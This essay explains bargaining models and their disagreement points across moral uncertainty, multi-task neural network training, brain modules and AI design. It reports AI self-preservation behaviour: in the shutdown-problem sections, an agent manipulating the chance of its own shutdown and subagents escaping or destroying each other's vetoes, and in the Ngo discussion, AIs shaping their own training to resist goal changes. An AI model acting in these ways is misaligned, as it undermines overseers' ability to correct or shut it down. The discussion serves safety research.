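Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right still has to act. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore the idea that the theories should bargain over what the person does. The person has a credence in each theory, meaning the probability they give to its being right, and theories with higher credence count for more. With two theories, the agreement maximises

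(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the outcome according to each theory, d₁ and d₂ are their fallback payoffs, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. With equal credences, this is the ordinary Nash bargaining solution.

An economist can measure what a union and a firm live on during a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they disagreed. They conclude that the theorist should pick whichever disagreement point leads to satisfactory advice, and they suggest three candidates:

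- The worst outcome, in which each theory gets the lowest value that any available option has for it. They call this the anti-utopia point.
- A random dictator, in which a lottery selects one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the person does what that theory ranks highest.
- Doing nothing, or doing whatever the person would do for non-moral reasons.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the choice of fallback. Suppose a person is torn between a utilitarian theory and a rights theory and has three options. Option A is worth 1 to the utilitarian theory and 0 to the rights theory, option B is worth 0.7 to both, and option C is worth 0 to the utilitarian theory and 1 to the rights theory. The person can also choose between options by lottery, which gives each theory the average value.

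With equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0), option B wins. Its product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while a coin toss between A and C gives only 0.25. Now suppose that disagreement means doing nothing, and that doing nothing is worth 0.6 to the utilitarian theory and 0 to the rights theory. If the person chooses A with probability t and B otherwise, the product of the gains is

(0.1 + 0.3t)(0.7 − 0.7t)

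This is largest when t is one third, so the person should choose A one time in three and B otherwise. This mix is worth 0.8 to the utilitarian theory and 0.467 to the rights theory.

The options and the person's beliefs are the same as before. The theorist's choice of a new disagreement point leads to the same lottery as keeping the original point of (0, 0) and raising the person's credence in the utilitarian theory from 50% to 80%.

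The candidates also differ from one another when the credences are unequal. The table assumes an 80% credence in the utilitarian theory, with doing nothing worth 0 under that theory and 0.6 under the rights theory.

| Disagreement point | Fallbacks (utilitarian, rights) | Value of the agreement (utilitarian, rights) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.47 |
| Random dictator | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.89, 0.25 |
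| Doing nothing | 0, 0.6 | 0.70, 0.70 |

In the last row, a theory that the person thinks is probably wrong does as well as the one they think is probably right.

Even an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient animals or only of humans. The table gives the value of four applications.

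| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms mostly humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal and each theory's fallback is its worst outcome. Without the migraine application, the fallbacks are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the application lowers the fallback of the theory that counts all animals from 10 to −50, so cash wins by 600 to 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by ignoring any option that is worse than another on one theory and no better on the other.

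A fallback that is bad enough for the theory a person favors can also let a theory they hardly believe determine the choice. If only A and C are available and the person has a 99% credence in the utilitarian theory, a disagreement point of (0, 0) gives A a 99% chance. If the utilitarian theory's disagreement value were −100 and the rights theory's were still 0, the person should choose C for certain, but nobody can check whether −100 is the right number.

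Greaves and Cotton-Barratt at first tentatively judged the bargaining approach worse than at least one form of its main rival, which picks the option with the highest credence-weighted average value across theories. In the version they published in 2024, they concluded only that neither approach was clearly better.

### Giving each theory some property

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a more concrete fallback. They treat each theory as the owner of a share of the person's resources equal to their credence in it. If the theories can't agree, the person spends each share as its theory recommends. Someone torn between two charities would then split their donations between the two, as many people feel they should.

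In one of their cases, Jane thinks it equally likely that creating happy people is good or wrong. One theory favours funding a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two programmes would cancel each other out. Each theory values giving all her money to its own programme at 10 and giving it all to the rival programme at −10. Both value giving it to malaria nets at 3. If the theories fail to agree, each spends half the money on its own programme and both get 0, so they agree on the nets.

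Suppose instead that Jane has a 70% credence in the theory that favours fertility. That theory can now spend 70% of the money by itself, so its fallback is 4, while the other theory's is −4. Spending everything on nets would give the first theory only 3, which is less than its fallback, so that agreement is ruled out. Under the Nash bargaining solution, about 34% of the money goes to fertility and the rest to nets, which gives the first theory 5.4 and the other −1.4.

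A share of the money is like the farmer's field, since a theory can spend it without the other's consent. But its value depends on what the other theory does with the rest. Jane also has to respect the theories' property, because they cannot defend it themselves.

Some choices can't be divided among moral theories the way resources can. Suppose Jane could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it. She has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in one that tells her not to. Kaczmarek and two colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket. The fallback is then a random dictator, meaning that Jane follows the theory whose ticket is drawn. No trade between the two theories is possible here, so she pushes the man with a probability of 10%. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

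They therefore offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if the lottery will take place, but Jane then does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. Jane never pushes the man, which seems a better way to treat him, but the theory with 10% credence now has a fallback that she would never carry out.

The theorist must also decide which choices the theories bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. A different question matters much more under each theory. If the theories bargain over each question separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 to each theory on average. If they bargain over both at once, each gets its preferred option on the question that matters more to it, which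 is worth 9 to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest combining whatever choices the person can settle now, which here means bargaining over both questions at once.

### A veto and a default action

AI safety researchers have tried to design an agent that does its task, lets people shut it down, and doesn't try to influence whether they press the shutdown button. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest building one from two subagents. The task subagent acts as though nobody will press the button, and the shutdown subagent acts as though somebody will. At each step, the subagents must agree on an action, and if either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action instead.

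The two subagents can bargain easily because they have opposite expectations. The task subagent agrees to give up control if somebody presses the button, which it treats as impossible, and the shutdown subagent agrees to give up control if nobody does. Until then, every action must be at least as good for each of them as the default action. This participation constraint should stop the agent from making a later shutdown harder, for example by building a successor that resists shutdown.

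This fallback would actually happen, unlike a moral theory's. Either subagent can trigger it alone, and can do so again at the next step, much as any member of a legislature can under a unanimity rule. An experimenter could also measure its value to each subagent.

The default action is hard to choose. The shutdown subagent may prefer doing nothing to any other action, even though doing nothing seems a safe default to a designer. If so, the subagent will veto everything else and the agent will never do its task. Even if the shutdown subagent slightly preferred some other action, it would be in a very strong bargaining position. The table assumes that the subagents use the Nash bargaining solution to divide a benefit of 1, and that the default action is worth 0 to the task subagent.

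| Value of the default action to the shutdown subagent | Shutdown subagent's share | Task subagent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Wentworth and Lorell would like the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power. On these numbers, the designer could give it that power by choosing a default action that the shutdown subagent dislikes. But such an action would probably keep the agent busy when its subagents hadn't agreed on anything, and the designer may dislike that too.

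Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer could allocate bargaining power in some other way, since the vetoes don't determine how far the agent pursues each goal. A commenter objected that they do, because each subagent can demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything else.

The objection is strong when the default action suits the subagent making the threat. If doing nothing is worth 0.8 to the shutdown subagent, it would veto an offer of 0.7. If doing nothing is worth 0 to it, it would lose 0.2 by vetoing an offer of 0.2, so the threat is credible only if it expects a better offer later. A designer can therefore influence how the subagents divide the gains from agreement, but can't leave either of them with less than its fallback while the vetoes remain.

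The veto can also block useful investments. In another commenter's example, an action yields −1 now and 10 at every later step, while the default action yields 0 throughout. The shutdown subagent is certain that the agent will stop after the first step, so it counts only the loss. The reply was that the shutdown subagent has separate goals and needn't count that loss. This is true, but the designer then has to specify those goals so that the subagent blocks dangerous actions and allows useful ones.

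The proposal also assumes that the subagents can make binding contracts, whereas Kocherlakota's farmers had no court to enforce them. It assumes too that the subagents can't escape from the negotiation. Wentworth and Lorell list escape as an unsolved problem, and a commenter added that each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other to remove the other's veto.

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* describes a failed design in which the agent maximises the expected product of its two subagents' payoffs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. This implicitly sets both fallbacks at the worst possible outcome. The agent does shut down when somebody presses the button. But suppose the product is 0.6 with a press and 0.4 without one, and the chance of a press is 10%. The expected product is then 0.42. If the agent could raise the chance to 50% by lowering both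 products by 0.02, the expected product would be 0.48, so it would try to get itself shut down. If the product were higher without a press, the agent would try to prevent one.

Other fallbacks would change these products, but the incentive would disappear only if the two happened to be equal. The attempt doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, because the agent in the attempt has ordinary beliefs about the button, while their subagents act as though they cannot affect it.

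### Tasks that bargain over an update

Tasks that share a neural network can interfere with each other during training. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, reduce this interference with Nash-MTL, a method that treats each training step as a bargain between the tasks. If the bargain fails, the network's weights stay as they are and every task's payoff is 0.

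As before, gᵢ is the direction that improves task i fastest, so a small change x in the weights improves the task by gᵢ · x. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these improvements or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms, with a limit on the length of x. The solution follows in four steps:

1. At a given x, the sum of logarithms rises fastest in the direction Σ gᵢ/(gᵢ · x).
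2. If a change helps every task, a longer change in the same direction helps them more, so the best x has the maximum length. At that point, the direction from step 1 must be parallel to x, since otherwise turning x slightly would raise the sum.
3. So x is a weighted sum of the tasks' directions, x = Σ αᵢgᵢ. Ignoring the overall length, the weights are αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · x). This step assumes that no task's direction is a combination of the others.
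4. Write G for the matrix whose columns are the gᵢ, so that x = Gα. Substituting this into step 3 gives

GᵀGα = 1/α

where 1/α means that each entry of α is replaced by its reciprocal.

Suppose one task's direction is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 10). The equation becomes α₁ = 1/α₁ and 100α₂ = 1/α₂, so the weights are 1 and 0.1 and the agreed direction is (1, 1). Adding the two directions without weights would give (1, 10), which favors the second task only because its vector is longer. For a step of length 1, the unweighted sum improves the tasks by about 0.10 and 9.95, while Nash-MTL improves them by about 0.71 and 7.07.

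Because the fallback is zero, a sufficiently small agreed step never makes any task worse, and training stops when no step can improve them all. A different fallback would change the step's direction. If the first task improved by 0.6 whenever bargaining failed, the agreed step would be (0.87, 0.49) instead of (0.71, 0.71). But nothing in the network could produce that improvement, since the training program makes every update.

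The method worked relatively well on a chemistry benchmark in which one network predicts 11 properties of molecules. Its prediction errors were on average 62% higher than those of separate networks, compared with 178% higher when the network was trained on the simple sum of the tasks' errors. A simpler method that also ignores differences in scale reached 78%, so most of the gain seems to come from stopping tasks with numerically large errors from dominating, and much less from the rest of the bargaining solution.

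Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, extended the method to networks with one main task and several helper tasks. Each task has a bargaining power pᵢ, and the equation becomes GᵀGα = p/α. With powers of 0.8 and 0.2, the solution for the two tasks above is the direction (2, 1). The training program learns each task's power from how much that task improves the main task on new data, so a harmful helper loses its influence regardless of its disagreement payoff.

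*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the original equation to the specialised sub-networks, or experts, inside some large language models. Each expert pulls a shared base expert toward its own weights, and disagreement leaves the base expert unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues note that bargainers often try to improve their disagreement point, but the experts can't improve theirs because the method fixes it at zero.

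Another successor has no disagreement point. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts a bargaining rule proposed in 2025. Its method adds up the directions that improve each task, giving a task more weight the further the network is from that task's preferred point. The simplest version scales every gᵢ to length 1 before adding them. With only two tasks, this always gives the same direction as Nash-MTL, so in that case the direction can be found without the tasks' zero fallbacks.

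The methods can differ when there are more tasks. In a simulation where a robot arm learned ten tasks, Nash-MTL completed 97% of them and the simplest version of the new method 89%. When Murthy and colleagues raised one task's rewards to the fourth power, the new method still completed 85%, but training with Nash-MTL became too unstable to produce a result. An exact Nash-MTL step also ignores the length of each gᵢ, so the instability may have come from solving the equation approximately when the lengths were very different.

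### Bargaining without a disagreement point

Some economists avoid choosing a disagreement point. *Fallback Bargaining*, by Brams and Kilgour, describes a procedure in which each party ranks the options. The parties first consider only their top choices, then their top two, and so on, until some option is on everyone's list. The name refers to falling back to less preferred options, not to fallback payoffs.

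de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, use this rule to model one person with two selves. Each self gives an option one point for every available option that it ranks lower, and the person chooses the option whose lower score is highest. For example, one self might care about how close an apartment is to work and the other about the local schools.

Suppose the close apartment has poor schools and the distant one has good schools. Each gets one point from one self and none from the other, so they tie. Now add a third apartment, between them in distance, with the worst schools. The close apartment now gets two points for distance and one for schools. The distant one gets two for schools but still none for distance, so the person chooses the close one.

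People behave like this in many experiments. They choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is added, and a middling option more often when an extreme one is added. The two-self model explains both effects with a single rule, which counts in its favour. But other models can explain at least some of these choices without bargaining between selves, so the experiments are weak evidence that the selves exist.

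The rule ignores the strength of each party's preferences. In the earlier example, it selects option B, which was worth 0.7 to both theories. It would still select B if B were worth only 0.1 to both, although a coin toss between A and C would be worth 0.5 to each. In that case, the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0) would select the coin toss.

Counting options doesn't work when the number of options is infinite, such as when hunger and curiosity can divide a day at any point. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, replace the count with the fraction of all options that a party likes less. If hunger gets 60% of the day, it scores 0.6 and curiosity scores 0.4, so the best compromise is an equal split.

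But the theorist has to decide how to measure that fraction. If each option is weighted in proportion to hunger's share, the compromise gives hunger 71% of the day. With payoffs equal to shares of the day, the Nash bargaining solution would give hunger the same amount if its fallback were 0.41 and curiosity's were 0. The choice of measure can therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of a disagreement point.

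Echenique and Núñez also designed a procedure that leads to their compromise. One party proposes a set of options. The other either picks one or proposes a different set, at least as large, from which the first party must choose. Suppose hunger offers curiosity any division that gives hunger at least 70% of the day. Curiosity could reply with the divisions that give hunger at most 30%, and hunger could then get no more than 30%. To avoid this, hunger offers every division that gives it at least half, and curiosity picks the equal split.

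The procedure needs no disagreement point because it doesn't allow the parties to disagree. Its rules need an enforcer, and Echenique and Núñez suggest an arbitrator or, for two feuding Roman consuls, perhaps the senate. A designer could enforce them for the modules of an artificial agent. Without an enforcer, we would still have to compare the equal split with what hunger could get by breaking it.

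## Whether components have what the models require

An arbitrator can impose a compromise on components that remember nothing and expect nothing. Without one, the components have to hold each other to the deal, as Kocherlakota's farmers do. The economic models then assume that each party:

1. has interests of its own, so that some outcomes suit it better than they suit the others;
2. keeps some record of how the others have treated it;
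3. behaves differently depending on that record;
4. has some forecast of what its behaviour will lead to;
5. lasts long enough, as the same party, for the others to reward or punish it.

A farmer meets all five conditions, but components meet them unevenly.

### What drives and modules have

A designer can give a module interests by giving it a separate reward. Evolution is less likely to do anything similar, since the genes behind hunger and curiosity mostly succeed or fail together. The best-studied exception is conflict between genes inherited from different parents. Haig's *Genomic Imprinting* describes conflicts within one organism between agents that have different "fitness functions".

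Suppose a man can help a half-sister who shares only his mother. A gene he got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in his half-sister too, so such genes gain if helping gives her more than two extra children for each child he forgoes. The genes he got from his father gain nothing from her children. If he has one fewer child and she has three more, the two sets of genes have opposite interests. Some genes can act on this difference, because chemical marks make their activity depend on which parent they came from.

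The biologist Robert Trivers concluded that people literally have a maternal self and a paternal self. Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, doubts that such agents evolved, but finds it plausible that existing brain systems became proxies for maternal or paternal genes. In experiments with mouse embryos, cells with only maternal genes contributed a lot to the cortex and little to the hypothalamus, while cells with only paternal genes did the reverse. Being a proxy would give a brain system interests of its own, but wouldn't make it able to negotiate.

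A component's record of past treatment can be very simple. Each module in Humphrys's house robot kept only an estimate of its usual loss. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from a research programme in which Richard Ngo was the mentor, gives a human example. Bob is a vegan whose family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whether he eats it or refuses, one of his preferences loses, and he feels guilty. The guilt is both a record of the loss and a response to it, since it pushes him to make amends, perhaps by giving money to an animal charity or by being especially grateful to his family.

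A component that can't forecast can learn from experience instead, provided it can observe whether there has been a breach. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that any breach of an equal split leads to permanent fighting, worth 0.25 a day. A hunger module that can observe a past breach will learn to value keeping the deal at 3.54 and seizing the day at 2. It doesn't have to imagine the fighting, because the low value of the days after a breach reduces the value it learns to put on the breach itself. If the module can't tell those days from any others, it must put the same value on tomorrow whatever it does today, so seizing the day looks better by 0.293, the immediate gain.

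Selection can also replace foresight, as it did for plasmids with toxin–antitoxin systems. Both substitutes depend on breaches and punishments having happened often enough in the past, so a component that relies on these substitutes may respond badly to a new fallback.

| Component | Interests | Record of past treatment | Response to that record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module in the grid-world agent | Its own reward | Only its current level | More influence as its need grows | Learned values |
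| Module in the house robot | Its own reward | Its usual loss when others act | Competes harder where it has lost | Learned values |
| Task in a shared network | Its own error | Only its current error | Often a larger gradient | None |
| Visceral processes in Salamon's model | Walks, meals and so on | The planner's credit | They stop following the planner | Expectations from past plans |
| Moral theory | Its ranking of outcomes | None | None | Whatever the person works out |

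The grid-world module gains influence during any shortage, as much when water is scarce as when another module has monopolised the body. This gives it some protection, but during a drought the other modules can't stop its influence from rising by keeping to a deal.

### Conflict in a brain with one purpose

Natural selection may not remove conflict between an animal's components, even though such conflict seems to waste effort. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best one can contain "selfish" agents in conflict, even if selection acts only on the whole animal.

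A hypothetical animal shows how limits could have this effect. It should approach a patch whenever the food there outweighs the danger. A single unit that made this decision would need connections to every signal about food and danger. Two smaller units can do the same job, one that receives only signals about food and pushes the animal forward, and another that receives only signals about danger and pushes it back. With food at 6 and danger at 4, the animal correctly approaches. But the food unit would push just as hard if the danger were 40, and the amount of food likewise has no effect on the danger unit. Each unit acts as though only one thing mattered, yet together they serve the animal well with fewer connections.

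*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev 2010) gives another reason for conflict to survive. In its model, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own preference. Suppose the best action is 5, the advisers recommend 5 and 8, and the third module prefers 6, so the animal does 5. If a harmful mutation moves the second adviser from 8 to 9, the animal still does 5, whereas in a fully connected brain every mutation affects behaviour. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run than the fully connected one. When the environment fluctuates in ways the animals can't detect, conflict also makes individuals behave differently from one another, so the whole population doesn't make the same mistake.

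These models explain why a brain might contain components with separate aims, but their components don't meet the second and third conditions. The adviser that recommends 8 keeps recommending 8 however often it loses, and the food unit never pushes less hard today in return for a turn tomorrow.

Evidence from real brains has the same limitation. In a 2026 study, an international team compared computer models of brain activity in humans, macaques and mice. According to the University of Oxford, models in which regions could suppress each other's activity consistently did better than models in which all interactions were cooperative. Suppression is competition, but two regions could suppress each other without either making its behaviour depend on a deal.

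### Goals as members of a coalition

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* makes the fullest case for treating components as parties. Ngo, who co-developed the probability model of subagents described earlier, considers how an AI's goals might change as it becomes more intelligent. He makes three assumptions. First, an agent's goals behave like subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation. Second, the agent also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic, and bargains with those goals over how to do so. Third, outside incentives don't dictate the result, but they affect how strong each goal's bargaining position is and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

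On this account, a fairly unintelligent goal can keep its influence over a much more intelligent agent because it gained that influence earlier. Ngo compares this to how his childhood goals affect his behaviour as an adult. He adds that as an agent gains resources, it needs only a small share of them to respect its old goals.

Ngo calls all of this speculative. He finds the first assumption plausible for high-level subagents, such as those corresponding to broad worldviews, but "less and less plausible" for lower-level ones. A worldview could include beliefs about which other views compete with it and what would happen if it lost, but hunger probably includes no such beliefs. The account therefore best fits components that are most like whole people, and hunger and curiosity are among the least like them.

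Ngo also asks what would make an agreement between goals binding. A later version of an agent may find an earlier version's promises burdensome and mistaken, and the earlier version was probably not clever enough to predict whether anyone would keep them. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Suppose that honouring an old commitment lowers each version's payoff by 1, that having its own commitment honoured by the next version raises its payoff by 3, and that the discount factor δ is 0.5. Honouring the old commitment then gives a net gain of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The present version gets this gain only if the next version's behaviour depends on what the present one does. If the next version would honour commitments anyway, or never would, the present version does better to break the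 old commitment and avoid the loss of 1.

The parties may also differ greatly in how far ahead they look. In an example from a comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a person has a hangover. Their motive to be productive has a strong reason to arrange for them to drink less in future, while their motive to drink doesn't care enough about next weekend to resist. A component with no interest in the future could lose its fallback without defending it. The commenter concedes that many people keep drinking for years, perhaps because the short-sighted motive is hard to suppress or becomes part of how they see themselves.

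### One chooser and one body

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common view that individual choice raises fewer problems than group choice. A person who judges options by several standards can run into the same trouble as a committee. Suppose someone ranks three flats as follows:

| Flat | Rent | Size | Distance from work |
|---|---|---|---|
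| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on two standards out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a person who follows the majority of standards will keep switching among the three. Kavka also defended the idea of an internal prisoner's dilemma, in which each part of a person pursues its own concern and all of them do worse as a result. This dilemma requires parts that act, whereas the cycle requires only standards, such as rent and size, and size can't retaliate if the person chooses the small flat.

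Economists can often explain inner conflict without any parts at all. In a model by Gul and Pesendorfer, a person has a single preference over menus, and resisting temptation is costly. The value of a menu is

highest u + v on the menu − highest v on the menu

where u measures how good an option is and v how tempting it is. Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5. With the burger added, the person still chooses the salad, since 5 is more than 4, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. This person would pay to eat at a vegetarian restaurant, which could look like one self restraining another, although the model contains only one person. Gul and Pesendorfer show that, for finite decision problems, the standard model of a person as a series of conflicting selves can be rewritten in this form.

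Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, raises a similar doubt about someone who vows at breakfast not to watch television but watches it in the evening. The reversal might reflect two agents fighting for control, one person whose preferences change over time, or only different histories of reward.

So an agent's choices, consistent or not, don't prove whether it has components. An essay on Econlib (2006) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer themselves as writing that if addicts turned out to choose consistently, it would be absurd to conclude that the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion, does not exist. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* proposes that several brain systems value options in different ways and compete for control, with no common scale of value, even if an animal sometimes appears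 to maximise one thing.

Some patterns of choice are also hard to describe with one ranking. *Selection processes for subagents* points out that nobody can trick a competitive market into a series of trades that is sure to lose money, yet a single utility function generally can't explain what the market does. Two drives with vetoes can behave the same way. Suppose option X is worth 3 to hunger and 1 to curiosity, Y is worth 1 and 3, and an improved X is worth 3.1 and 1.1. An animal that has X will refuse to swap it for Y, because hunger would lose. An animal that has Y will refuse to swap it for even the improved X, because curiosity would lose. But an animal that has X will swap it for the improved X. No single ranking allows all three choices, since X would have to be at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as the improved X, and the improved X better than X. A one-person model could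 still fit these choices if the value of an option depended on what the animal already has.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's objection concerns action. In a 1989 article, she argued that people are unified at any given time because they must act and have only one body to act with. Someone with conflicting desires has to settle on one course of action, and deliberates as someone who chooses among those desires. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she rejected the view that action is the outcome of a battle between reason and passion, arguing that a movement that merely results from the winning force doesn't belong to the person as a whole.

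But the need for a single action doesn't settle how an agent arrives at it. A legislature has to pass one budget, and its members bargain over it. The grid-world agent also has only one body, yet none of its four modules is in charge. Korsgaard's argument is more convincing as an account of how a person should regard their own desires. It also identifies a limit on the economic models, because if some part of the agent weighs the components' claims by its own standards, a component's fallback matters only as far as that part takes it into account.

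### Parties that someone can rewrite

A farmer who breaks a promise to a neighbour will still be there next year and still want food, but a component may not survive that long or keep the same preferences. Training can change a module's preferences, a designer can merge two modules or delete one, and a person's drives change with age. Firms also merge and go bankrupt, but a trading partner can't rewrite what a firm's owners want.

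A random risk of replacement works like impatience. If training has a chance m of replacing a component each day, the component has reason to act as though its discount factor were δ(1 − m). In the two-drive example with fallbacks of 0.5, an equal split needs a discount factor of at least 0.586. If δ is 0.9, the split survives a 20% daily risk, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.72, but not a 40% risk, which lowers it to 0.54.

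The threat is more serious if replacement depends on what the component does, as when a designer deletes any module that disrupts the agent's work. With δ at 0.9 and a fallback of 0.5, hunger would accept no less than 30% of the day. If the designer deletes it as soon as it breaks a deal, its fallback is 0, and 1% of the day is enough to keep it cooperative. The possibility of deletion makes compromises easier to sustain but removes nearly all of the component's protection.

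Ngo considers the objection that ordinary training changes an AI's goals without the goals' consent. He replies that, in the long term, AIs may influence their own training by selecting or creating the data, by choosing what to explore or how to think based on how training will change them, or by persuading people to train them differently. These methods would give a high-level goal some defence, but a drive or a small module could hardly use them. Ngo also notes that subagents have little reason to trust that a top-down reorganisation by their agent will serve them. He suggests that many small local adjustments might be easier to trust.

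### Changing a fallback that nobody uses

Bargaining and mechanical competition can produce the same behaviour. If an animal spends half its time eating and half exploring, its drives may have reached a compromise, or two rising needs may be taking turns. The two explanations predict different results when a fallback improves but is never used. Under the Nash bargaining solution, raising hunger's deadlock payoff from 0 to 0.2 raises its share from 0.5 to 0.6, even though no deadlock occurs. Under mechanical competition, a payoff that never arrives should have no effect on the drives' shares.

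Ngo's essay contains an example of such a fallback. A subagent that shares human values might gain influence over an AI because it could easily warn people about the other subagents, "even if it never actually does so".

If improving a component's fallback didn't change the split, that wouldn't always rule out bargaining. When a deal is held together only by what follows a breach, a better fallback matters only once it makes breaking the deal worthwhile, so the experimenter has to make the improvement large enough. With δ at 0.9, an equal split lasts until hunger's fallback passes 0.674. Raising the fallback from 0.5 to 0.6 could therefore leave the split unchanged, while raising it to 0.75 would mean that hunger needs 60% of the day to keep to the deal.

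A modular learner is the best place to run the test. The difficulty is that a module has to know about a payoff it isn't receiving, so the experimenter could proceed in four steps:

1. Train two modules, each able to halt the agent, with a signal that shows both of them whether hunger gets 0 or 0.2 during a stoppage.
2. Once stoppages have ceased, switch off further learning.
3. Change the signal and measure how the modules share the agent's time before any new stoppage occurs.
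4. Repeat the experiment with modules that can't halt the agent, where the same stoppages occur at random during training.

If hunger's share rises in both versions, the signal has probably just made food seem more important. If it rises only in the version where hunger can halt the agent, that would point to bargaining. The experimenter could then test a signal value that never appeared in training, such as 0.4. A module that has learned a fixed response to each signal might fail to adjust, while one that predicts the effects of a stoppage should get a share of about 0.7.

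No published experiment on components appears to have done this, and recent designs mostly avoid bargaining. *PsychoAgent* (2026) represents inner conflict in a language-model agent by listing competing pressures in the prompt, but one controller makes every decision. If the prompt described a neglected pressure as able to cause more trouble, the controller might well give it more weight, but this would be one model acting out a negotiation. *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes a system that combines several policies by minimising a single quantity, and proves that the process settles on the best combination. That system gives a policy no incentive to hold out for a larger role. Dulberg and colleagues' frozen-level experiment changed one module's need, which affects behaviour directly.

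The closest results come from the American divorce reforms, which gave spouses an option that many never used but that apparently changed how they treated each other. Spouses meet all five conditions, but it is uncertain whether components do.

Within one person, an unused option can change behaviour for several other reasons. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, attributes inconsistent choices to a trade-off between how precisely the brain represents values and the resources that precision requires. Suppose the brain represents each option's value as a share of the total value on offer. Options worth 10 and 8 then differ by 0.11, but adding a third worth 6 reduces the difference to 0.08, so the person will choose the 8 over the 10 more often.

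A fixed rule for settling inner conflict can have a similar effect. In *Torn between want and should* (Borah and Garg 2021), a person first rules out the options that their "should-self" ranks lowest, then picks whatever their "want-self" likes best among the rest. Suppose the person always rules out one option, and the should-self prefers salad to pasta to a burger, while the want-self has the opposite order. If the menu has only salad and pasta, the person rules out pasta and eats salad. If it also has a burger, they rule out the burger and eat pasta. Adding the burger changes the choice even though the person doesn't eat it and neither self makes a threat.

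A test in people would therefore have to change what happens after a plan collapses without changing the options within it. Researchers could ask students to draw up a weekly timetable for study, friends and rest, then give each student a pass that becomes valid only if they abandon the timetable. Half the passes would pay for evenings out with friends and half for equally appealing evenings alone. If drives bargain, the first group should revise their timetables to include more time with friends and the second group more rest, even if nobody uses a pass. A far-sighted person acting as a single agent might also loosen the timetable to make giving up less tempting, but would probably do so in whatever way took the least time from study, regardless of which pass they held. A difference between the two groups would then be more informative than any change they shared.
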